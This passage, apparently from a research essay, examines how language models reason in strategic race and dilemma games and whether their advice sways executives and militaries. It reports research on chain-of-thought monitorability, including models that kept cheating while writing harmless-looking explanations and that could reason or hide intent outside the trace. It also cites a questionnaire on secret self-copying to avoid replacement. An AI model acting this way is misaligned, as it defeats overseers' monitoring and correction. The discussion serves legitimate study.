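Cobben and colleagues collected 12,255 traces from Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.2 playing the GT-HarmBench dilemmas. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check each trace for eight kinds of argument, and a trace could contain several. The examples in the table are invented lines for the NovaMind story, in which an executive either rushes a release or delays it to finish alignment work.

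| Kind of argument | What it appeals to | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategy | Game theory, such as a move that is best whatever the rival does | "Rushing is better for us whether or not Chronos delays." |
| Payoff maximisation | The player's own gain | "Rushing wins us most of the market." |
| Utilitarian | The total benefit to everyone | "Everyone is better off if we both delay." |
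| Rawlsian | Fairness, or protecting whoever is worst off | "The people with no backup power would pay for our haste." |
| Catastrophe prevention | Avoiding the worst outcome, even at the cost of a better average | "We can't risk a cascading blackout." |
| Precaution | Caution when the harm is uncertain | "We don't know what the system has learned, so we should wait." |
| AI safety | Dangers specific to AI | "A misaligned system should not run a power grid." |
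| Other stakes | Lives, the environment, security, law | "Regulators could prosecute us." |

Two common arguments have no category of their own. One is that the rival will not hold back, and the other is that an act is wrong whatever its consequences. Leaving out expectations about the rival is a serious gap, because doubt about the rival is the only selfish reason not to cooperate in a Stag Hunt.

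The same kind of argument can also support opposite moves. In Chicken, the worst outcome is a crash, so a player who wants to avoid it will yield. In the autonomous weapons story, the minister's worst outcome is being the only one to limit weapons, so avoiding the worst outcome favours accelerating. Catastrophe prevention appeared most often in Chicken, where it favours restraint.

### Which arguments accompany cooperation

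Cobben and colleagues compared traces from games that reached the best joint outcome with traces from games that did not. Payoff maximisation was 27 percentage points less common in the successful games. Utilitarian arguments were 21 points more common, Rawlsian arguments 13 points and AI safety arguments 10 points.

Two experts labelled 60 of the traces without seeing the outcomes. They agreed with Sonnet 5.5 almost as well as they agreed with each other, and all eight differences had the same direction in both experts' labels as in the model's. The sizes of the differences are much less certain. One expert found payoff maximisation in 33% of the successful traces and the other in 76%, so they disagreed about at least 14 of those 33 traces. None of the eight differences was statistically significant with the second expert's labels.

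In this comparison, a pair of copies succeeds or fails together, so a cooperating copy's trace counts as unsuccessful if the other copy defects. Failures in Battle of the Sexes also count, although nobody defects in that game. Payoff maximisation is therefore associated with bad joint outcomes, and only more loosely with defection.

Pooling four very different models creates a bigger problem. Suppose the two Claude models made utilitarian arguments in 60% of their traces and the other two models in 20%, regardless of what they chose. Since the Claude models succeed far more often, utilitarian arguments would still be about 18 points more common in successful games, close to the 21 points Cobben and colleagues found. Differences between models could therefore explain most of the link. Comparing successful and unsuccessful traces from the same model in the same type of game would be a better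 test.

A model can identify the dominant move and still not play it. Sonnet 4.5 made dominant-strategy arguments more often than the other three models, yet it cooperated in Prisoner's Dilemmas far more often than Qwen3 30B or DeepSeek V3.2. Opus 4.5 cooperated most and made the most utilitarian and AI safety arguments.

### Knowing the rules and losing track of the race

A well-argued reasoning trace is little help if the model has misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B's understanding of the race game by asking it 41 questions in several wordings, collecting 685 answers.

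| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling the rules | 97.4% |
| Scoring the end of a race | 53.3% |
| Working out the current state | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model did well when it could copy the answer from the rules and badly when it had to apply them. Only 32% of its answers used the requested one-line format, but Pham and colleagues could extract an answer from every reply, so poor formatting doesn't explain the low scores. The wording of the questions also explains little, because rewording changed the model's answer to 12 of the 41 questions but changed whether it was correct for only three. One of those three was about the player's own risk of a setback, and the other two were about scoring the end of a race.

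A model can state the rules correctly and still misjudge its position in the race. In an invented example, five rounds have passed at the 60% risk cap. The model has played Unsafe twice and is at 6 steps, while its rival has played Unsafe once and is at 5.5. The model correctly writes that a Safe move adds 1 step and an Unsafe move adds 1.5. But it wrongly concludes that playing Safe would leave it behind, because it compares its present position with the rival's next one.

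A Safe move takes the model to 7 steps, and the rival can reach only 6.5 or 7, so the model can't fall behind in this round. If the race ended there and the model won or tied, its chance of a setback would be 20% after a Safe move and 30% after an Unsafe one. Someone reading the trace might conclude that the model races because it fears falling behind, but the model has added incorrectly.

In a real race, the software reports the current positions in every prompt, so a model that is bad at updating them can still read where it is now. But it will misjudge where each move would take it. Planning a few rounds ahead, or working out whether retaliation would make an Unsafe move unprofitable, requires several such updates in a row.

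The human players had to pass a comprehension test, but the published audit covers none of the seven models in the main comparison, so confusion could also explain some of those models' moves.

### Giving the model the arithmetic

If poor arithmetic is the problem, supplying the right numbers should help. When Pham and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-7B a correct calculator result, its accuracy on the questions rose from 52.1% to 75.6%, but it still got about a quarter of them wrong.

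Pham and colleagues then tested whether better information changed the model's play. In 30 races, they added a "decision card" to the prompt, a table of the four possible combinations of moves in the current round. For each combination, it listed the player's immediate payoff, its progress and the effect on its setback risk. The card didn't reveal the rival's move or when the race would end. Another 30 races, matched for risk cap and length, used the ordinary prompt.

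The Unsafe rate was 52.0% with the ordinary prompt (95% confidence interval 48.0% to 55.9%) and 60.8% with the card (51.2% to 67.9%). Treating the two sets of races as independent gives a rough interval of about 0 to 18 percentage points for the increase, so the card may have had a sizeable effect or almost none. Because the races were matched, an interval calculated from the matched pairs would be more informative.

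The card shows that Unsafe has the higher immediate payoff, so a rise in Unsafe moves is a plausible response. But the combined rate can't show whether the model used the information well, because a player who understood the payoffs would have good reason to play Unsafe more at the 10% cap and less at the 90% cap. The average payoff hardly changed, from 42.77 without the card to 42.21 with it, so correct arithmetic apparently didn't make the model a better player.

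The card changed only 3.3% of first-round moves, or about two of the 60. Most of the difference built up over later rounds. A trace from round seven may therefore contain a sensible reason for a move, but in a situation the model would not have faced without a small change several rounds earlier.

### Do newer models understand the game?

Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, so a current model may not make the same mistakes. No one appears to have published a similar audit of a current model playing the race game. The closest evidence comes from Cobben and colleagues, who asked 2025 models to name the type of game in each story and find its Nash equilibrium.

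| Model | Named the game | Found the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91% | 81% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 47% |

The stronger models evidently understood most of these dilemmas, so misreading probably doesn't explain why Grok 4.1 Fast defected in nearly every Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5 Nano is closer to the pattern in the audit, because it could often name a game without working out its consequences. In the race game it played Safe most of the time and barely responded to the risk cap, as a generally cautious model would if it had not worked out the payoffs. Gemini 3 Flash did much better on the equilibrium questions, so a poor grasp of games is a less likely explanation for its high Unsafe rate.

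A one-off dilemma has no state to update, however, so these scores can't show that a model could follow a nine-round race. The strongest current models probably could, judging by their results in mathematics. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The race's arithmetic, adding half steps and multiplying a risk cap by a fraction, is far easier than those problems.

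Claude Opus 5's well-timed switch from Unsafe to Safe in the race game is also what we would expect if it had worked out the payoffs. But it would have made the same moves at the three caps tested if it just played Safe whenever a risk looked large. Asking Claude Opus 5 the audit's questions would help separate the two explanations and would cost much less than running more races.

### From forecast to move

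Even a model that understands the game may not act on its own reasoning. Forecasts of a rival's move are a good test of this, because researchers can check whether the forecast was right and whether the model's next move made sense given that forecast.

Early models often failed to turn a forecast into a good move. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023), models played rock-paper-scissors against opponents with simple patterns, such as copying the model's previous move. The models picked up some repeating patterns but didn't choose the right replies. Akata and colleagues (2025), whose work on repeated games Pham and colleagues cite, found a similar gap between forecasts and moves, but their work also suggests that writing a forecast down can sometimes help a model use it.

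In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), models played a game between a hider and a seeker and chose the action that a simulator rated best in 66.7% of 54 decisions. When the researchers supplied a belief about the opponent, the figure rose to 96.3%. Asking models to report their own beliefs did not reliably improve their inferences. The models could therefore use good information about an opponent, but writing about the opponent didn't reliably give them that information. The improvement doesn't prove that the models reasoned about what the opponent was thinking, because a simple rule, such as moving in the direction the belief points to, could also produce it.

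When a model writes "my rival will play Unsafe" in a race game trace, the forecast may be accurate without affecting the model's move, or inaccurate and still affect it. Researchers could test whether forecasts affect the model's moves by giving it different ones at the same point in a race. If it played Safe when told to expect a Safe move and Unsafe when told to expect an Unsafe one, the forecast would be influencing its choice.

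The simulations give mixed evidence on whether models' stated reasoning explains their moves. In the AI market run by Dave and colleagues, models mentioned a rival's breakthrough in their reasoning every time, which would lead a reader to expect a race, but their research budgets moved in no consistent direction. In Elbaum and Panter's simulation, asking the model to think about de-escalation reduced escalation. This is some evidence that the content of the reasoning affects the move, although the model may simply have been following the instruction.

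In Payne's nuclear crises, each model received its own written forecast before it chose an action, so the text could influence the decision. But a reader can't tell from the text whether a particular sentence did.

### Decisions that need no written reasoning

A trace is most likely to contain the real reasoning when the model can't solve the problem without writing out its reasoning. Emmons and colleagues (2025), cited in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), found that models struggle to evade a monitor (a program or another model that looks for misbehaviour) on tasks that require written reasoning.

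Fewer tasks now require models to write out their reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let AISI's monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how a model's training and design affect its traces. Better text prediction in the first stage of training and some changes to the model's architecture improved the ability to reason without a trace. Later training by reward, and training on text written by other models, could improve the ability to control what appears in the trace. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of how far people can rely on traces, but expect traces to become less revealing as models improve.

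Choosing between Safe and Unsafe in the race game takes little calculation, so a strong model could choose a move before it writes anything and then write a justification. A weak model may need the written steps, but it is also more likely to get them wrong. The game therefore gives researchers little reason to assume that either kind of model makes its decision in the reasoning trace.

A reasoning trace can fail to support the model's answer without any intent to deceive. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* tests models on grade-school maths, where deception would serve no purpose. Correct answers still often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. A model can presumably also reach a Safe move through an argument that doesn't support it.

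Training could make the problem worse. Baker and colleagues (2025), whom the same paper cites, found that when developers penalised bad reasoning in the trace, models kept cheating at their tasks but wrote harmless-looking explanations. A developer who penalised ruthless arguments in race simulations might likewise produce a model that still plays Unsafe but writes about responsibility.

Traces are still worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the trace catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only a model's actions, and that longer traces usually reveal more. Frontier models were mostly, though not perfectly, monitorable in this way. But catching misbehaviour is easier than explaining a choice, because a monitor only needs to find a warning sign, such as a plan to break a promise, even if the rest of the trace poorly explains why the model acted.

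### Using a trace as evidence

A model's written reasoning is better evidence for some claims than for others. If a model writes that it is level with its rival when it is half a step ahead, that is direct evidence of an error. If it states the position correctly, that is weaker evidence that it understood the race, because it may have copied the figures from the prompt. If it never mentions the public, that is weak evidence that it ignored them, since it may have considered them without writing about them.

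A stated reason is best read as a prediction about what the model would do if the facts were different. One of Sonnet 4.5's traces in GT-HarmBench shows how to test such a prediction. Two hospitals had to choose the same technical standard, Alpha or Beta, without communicating. The model recognised the game and chose Alpha. Its main stated reasons were that Alpha comes first in the alphabet and that the story mentions it first. Both reasons favour Alpha, but if the story mentioned Beta first, they would conflict, and the model's choice would show which reason mattered more.

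The same method works for the race game. If a model writes that it plays Safe because a 90% risk cap is too dangerous, researchers can lower the cap to 10% and change nothing else. If it writes that it plays Unsafe because its rival just did, they can change the rival's last move. A model that keeps making the same choice after its stated reason is removed must be choosing at least partly for some other reason. If the choice changes as the reason predicts, the fact it cited influenced the move, though the model may still have decided before it wrote the explanation.

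## What this implies for AI advisors on strategic decisions

An executive who asks a chatbot whether to delay a release isn't playing a game, and nobody adds up the chatbot's score afterwards. The simulations are a reason to worry about its advice only if four claims hold:

1. Models have leanings on speed, safety and cooperation.
2. A leaning that appears in a model's play also appears in its advice.
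3. Advice changes what people decide.
4. Many decision makers consult the same few models, so they make the same mistakes at the same time.

If all four are true, the way a few companies train their models could push an industry, or several governments, towards racing without anyone intending it. The effect is smaller if people follow advice only some of the time. In a hypothetical example, executives choose Unsafe 55% of the time when they decide alone, and they adopt an advisor's answer in one decision out of four. An advisor that recommends Unsafe 15% of the time lowers their overall rate to 45%, and one that recommends it 80% of the time raises it to about 61%. The 65-point difference between the advisors therefore changes how often the executives choose Unsafe by about 16 points.

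The strongest part of the argument is the evidence that models have leanings. Models playing under the same rules differ widely in their Unsafe rates. But a sentence about the executive's attitude to risk can move those rates by 50 to 98 points, so a leaning is more like a default that applies until the client mentions risk. Real clients usually mention it, because people asking for advice tend to explain what they fear and often what they would like to hear.

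### From play to advice

A model's play and its advice can look very different. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use when Jensen and colleagues asked it for advice, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 reached at least the level of a limited nuclear strike in 86% of the crisis games it played in Payne's study. The two studies used different model versions, scenarios and scoring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for advice, but it is still a reason not to predict a model's advice from its play.

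*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested whether 11 models favour AI when they give everyday advice. Each model ranked five recommendations in response to each of 100 questions about what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about studies and start-ups but in only 41% of those about investments. Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear, so the paper treats these figures as a measure of prominence, not bias.

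To look for bias in questions with known answers, the researchers matched 1,002 AI jobs in US Department of Labor records with 1,002 other jobs in the same occupation, industry and state, and asked the models to estimate the salaries. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. The researchers then swapped only the job titles in 495 of the pairs. An AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in those pairs actually paid only 2.7% more.

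In a third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and certificates university programmes had awarded. They overestimated the figures for AI programmes about 28% more than those for similar computing programmes, so a general bias towards technology doesn't explain the result. All 11 models were biased in the same direction on both salaries and degrees. However, Trabelsi and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' reasoning where they could, and a model that reasons at length might correct some of the error.

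None of these questions involved a rival, a safety cost or a possible disaster. A model that overrates AI careers might also overrate AI's dangers, and so give very cautious advice about a release. Even if this bias carried over directly to strategic advice, the effect would be small. In the LessWrong post's example, a side whose rival holds off prefers to hold off too once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%. An advisor that overrated the value of winning by 10% would raise that threshold to 10.9%. If it also overrated the harm by 10%, the threshold would stay at 10%.

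Hiring decisions bear more directly on safety. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with 566 real résumés and had a model rewrite each candidate's self-introduction to express trust in AI, scepticism about it, a neutral attitude or no attitude. The sceptical version stressed checking AI's work and leaving decisions to people, but it was not hostile to AI.

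Seven models then compared versions of the same résumé. All seven preferred the trusting version to the sceptical one, which it beat more often than it lost to by 42 to 81 percentage points. The models disagreed on whether the trusting version was better than the neutral one. GPT-4o favoured the trusting version by 37 points, and Gemini 3 Flash favoured the neutral one by 34. So the models penalised scepticism about AI more consistently than they rewarded trust in it. An AI laboratory that screened applicants this way would tend to reject the people most likely to ask for more testing, although Mao and colleagues found that real differences in qualifications limited the effect.

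GPT-4o also simulated company boards whose members all shared one attitude to AI. The boards voted on proposals, some of which contained a fatal flaw such as a breach of regulations or inconsistent figures. AI-trusting boards approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, while sceptical boards approved 14.9%. In this test, the sceptical boards' caution did not lead them to reject more sound proposals, since both kinds of board approved 97.5% of those.

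This is weak evidence about human boards, because the prompt set how far each member should trust AI, and models tend to follow their assigned personas. The result for neutral boards is more interesting because the prompt described their members only as pragmatic users of AI. They still approved flawed plans to hand executive authority to AI 36 points more often than other flawed plans, compared with a gap of 8 points when the persona did not mention AI. Briefly mentioning AI use in a persona may therefore be enough to make a simulated executive too willing to delegate to AI.

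*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) raises a more general objection, that a model's answer about a described situation is a poor guide to what an AI agent, a model connected to software that lets it take actions, would do in it. In the paper's example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in the same position would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about a new model. It would have to work out that the email was about its own replacement, and nobody would offer it a choice between copying itself and not.

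Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Their objection is strongest for agents that carry out a strategy themselves. A chatbot that only gives advice is in a situation closer to the questionnaire, since it also answers in text. But a chatbot advising a real minister would receive intelligence summaries and a draft treaty instead of a 300-word dilemma. The hardest part might be recognising that the rival would cooperate if it felt safe.

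Trabelsi and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that a model's underlying preferences could influence its advice, so a link between how a model plays and how it advises is plausible. Researchers could test for this link by giving each model the same positions from the race game twice, once to play and once to advise a player. If the models ranked in the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in both roles, a model's aggressive play would be a useful warning that its advice may be aggressive too.

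### How governments and armed forces use models

In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy for giving three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at every classification level, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. The article also describes the military's push to use AI to analyse intelligence, choose targets, and manage budgets and supplies.

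Most of this work is not strategic advice. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, identifies possible targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage after a strike (Defense One, 2026). Strategic uses are harder to document. According to a policy brief from HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, the US military reportedly began testing five language models in a simulated conflict in 2023. Cobben and colleagues cite an October 2025 news report that the commander of the US Eighth Army was interested in using generative AI to inform how he leads.

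Governments have little reason to disclose more, and *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) points out that their suppliers have little reason to either, so the most consequential uses are the hardest for outsiders to see. Pozniak and Sania searched 79,954 records for research that evaluates AI for foreign policy work and found 12 papers. They screened mostly titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some, but the published research is clearly thin compared with the ambition of Hegseth's strategy.

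A language model's output influenced a US military decision in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that an intelligence report had described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military made plans to intercept the ship. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to produce the report, and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

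According to CNN's unnamed sources, armed personnel were planning to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air. The error was discovered before the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Biddle and The Jerusalem Post both rely on CNN's account, so they don't confirm it independently.

The incident is evidence that a model's output can set armed forces in motion. The model supplied a false fact and people apparently decided how to respond, so this is not an example of a model leaning towards escalation, and a peaceable advisor could have made the same mistake.

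### Whether advice changes decisions

One near miss can't show how often people follow a model's advice or how far it shifts their decisions. To measure that, researchers could give officers or officials the same crisis scenario and randomly assign each person no AI advisor, a cautious one or an aggressive one. Comparing the decisions of people with cautious and aggressive advisors would show how much an advisor's leaning affects them. Comparing advised people only with unadvised ones would be less informative, because reading any advice also makes people spend longer on the problem.

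Research on ordinary users suggests that a model may affect people's confidence more than their accuracy. Defense One (2026) quotes a February 2026 Princeton paper on chatbots that flatter their users. The paper found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour had a similar effect to showing people only evidence for what they already believed, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a similar concern about leaders who rely on AI-assisted information in a nuclear crisis, even if AI has no role in the launch decision.

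Flattery creates a different problem from the one in the original argument. A flattering model would give executives good reasons to launch or to wait, depending on which they already favored. The advice would strengthen each person's own leaning, and the model's leaning would matter less. An industry already under pressure to race could still race faster, because most of the people asking would want to hear that speed was justified.

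*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites a 2021 study by Emery, which found that computer assistance could make play in wargames more rational but also lead to more nuclear use. Those computers were not language models, but the finding is a reason to measure what advised players do as well as how well they reason.

### Many clients, few models

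Shared mistakes are more dangerous than separate ones, even if each government is no more likely to get bad advice. Suppose five governments each have a 10% chance of getting bad advice in a crisis. If their advisors make mistakes independently, the chance that all five get bad advice is 1 in 100,000. If all five consult one model and it gives them the same answer, the chance is 1 in 10. Pozniak and Sania warn of this kind of failure across ministries and allied countries that share suppliers.

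The race game results support the concern, because most models played in only a few ways, while people varied much more. Replacing many executives with copies of one model would remove most of that variety. It would also make the clients predictable, since a rival with access to the model could ask it the same question and prepare for the answer.

Differences in prompts and tools would reduce the overlap. Clients write different prompts, which strongly affect what models choose. American agencies also use a mixture of tools under different orders and safety standards, according to the officials quoted in The Jerusalem Post. This mixture makes it less likely that one flaw affects them all. In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, worried about military users depending on a single untrustworthy tool. He called this his core concern about Anthropic, whose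 models President Trump had by then barred the federal government from using.

Agreement between advisors can also help. In the one-off dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better when paired with a copy of itself than with other models, because both copies chose restraint. Two rival companies that want to pause but don't trust each other might benefit from consulting the same cautious model, especially if each knew the other was too. Agreement is dangerous when the advisors share a habit of racing or an error about the facts.

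### The case for using models anyway

People who defend using models in wargames mostly argue that they make games cheaper and easier to repeat. Exercises with human experts are expensive, and *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026) notes that the expertise to design good ones is scarce. Pham and colleagues ran 210 races in their main comparison alone, about five times as many games as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran in nearly four years. Software such as Snow Globe, from *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, would let a small team rehearse a decision many times before inviting the experts.

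Models can also suggest options that nobody had listed, such as the conditional cooperation they proposed in Jensen and colleagues' arms control scenarios. Payne thinks simulations could help with practical questions such as how rivals should communicate in a crisis. Rivera and colleagues suggest that comparing models with human players could reveal the humans' biases, but they want governments to hold off on using models for high-stakes decisions until there is more research.

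The main objection is that a model is a bad substitute for a person. Margo Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that professional wargame designers care more about how players reach a decision than about who wins. Human players hold grudges and forget things, and even the best-informed official knows less than a model. An essay in War on the Rocks calls wargames between models a "category error", because a wargame exists to study human thinking under pressure, not to find the best strategy.

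Those are strong reasons not to use a model to predict what a foreign leader will do. They matter less when a team uses a model to suggest more options, because people can judge an option on its merits whoever suggested it. Rehearsing a plan against a simulated rival falls between these two uses. An unexpected move by the simulated rival can expose a gap in the plan, but if it never makes that move, the team has learned almost nothing about whether the real rival would.

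Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl set a stricter condition: no wargame run with models should inform policy without an auditable safety case. This is a written argument, backed by evidence and open to outside checking, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a simulated AI race, the case would have to name the decision the game is meant to inform, and give evidence that the models understood the rules and that the result held when the wording, model and referee changed. Few of the simulations described so far would pass. Many human wargames would have trouble passing too, so the requirement makes more sense when a game is used to predict what a rival will do than when it is used to come up with ideas.

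As a more modest safeguard, Pozniak and Sania propose dividing foreign policy work into small tasks that evaluators can test separately, such as summarising a treaty or listing a rival's possible replies, and having people combine the results. They also say the tests should reward a model for showing trade-offs and uncertainty rather than force it to give a single answer. This approach would have helped with the Chinese ship only if someone had tested how well the chatbot identified cargo.

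Buyers also have to test the version they will use. *WARBENCH* (2026), which tests models on 136 military scenarios, found catastrophic failures in models compressed to run on smaller machines. It recommends that armed forces require models to score highly on compliance with legal constraints and to estimate uncertainty reliably when information is incomplete. It also concludes that current models aren't ready to make tactical decisions unsupervised.

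### Checks for a careful user

An executive or official can test a piece of advice without running a simulation. Most of the checks below take only a few minutes.

| Check | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Confirm each important fact from its original source. | A chatbot's mistake about a cargo led to preparations to board a Chinese ship. |
| Write down a decision before asking for advice. | The Princeton researchers found that a chatbot raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. |
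| Ask for options before listing any. | Models that could reject the menu of Jensen and colleagues often proposed conditional cooperation. |
| Ask the same question several times. | Jensen and colleagues got five matching answers to a crisis prompt only 43% of the time. |
| Reverse the order of the options. | Shuffling the options lowered success in the Coordination games of Cobben and colleagues by 10.5 points. |
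| Describe the goal once as winning and once as avoiding disaster. | League and Dawson's border crisis turned nuclear after they told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. |
| Calculate payoffs and risks separately. | The small model that Pham and colleagues audited got only 16.7% of expected payoffs right. |
| Change the fact that the model gives as its main reason. | In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, models always mentioned a rival's breakthrough, but their budgets moved in no consistent direction. |
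| Consult a model from another developer. | Most models' play in the race game covered only a small part of the human range. |

It also helps to ask the question again from the rival's side. Suppose the officer at the fictional company NovaMind asks the model whether to rush a release and gets the answer "rush". The officer then describes the same situation as the competitor, Chronos, would see it, and gets the same answer. If both companies followed that advice, each would be worse off than if both had delayed. The officer would then have good reason, before deciding on a launch date, to look for an agreement that Chronos can't quietly break.
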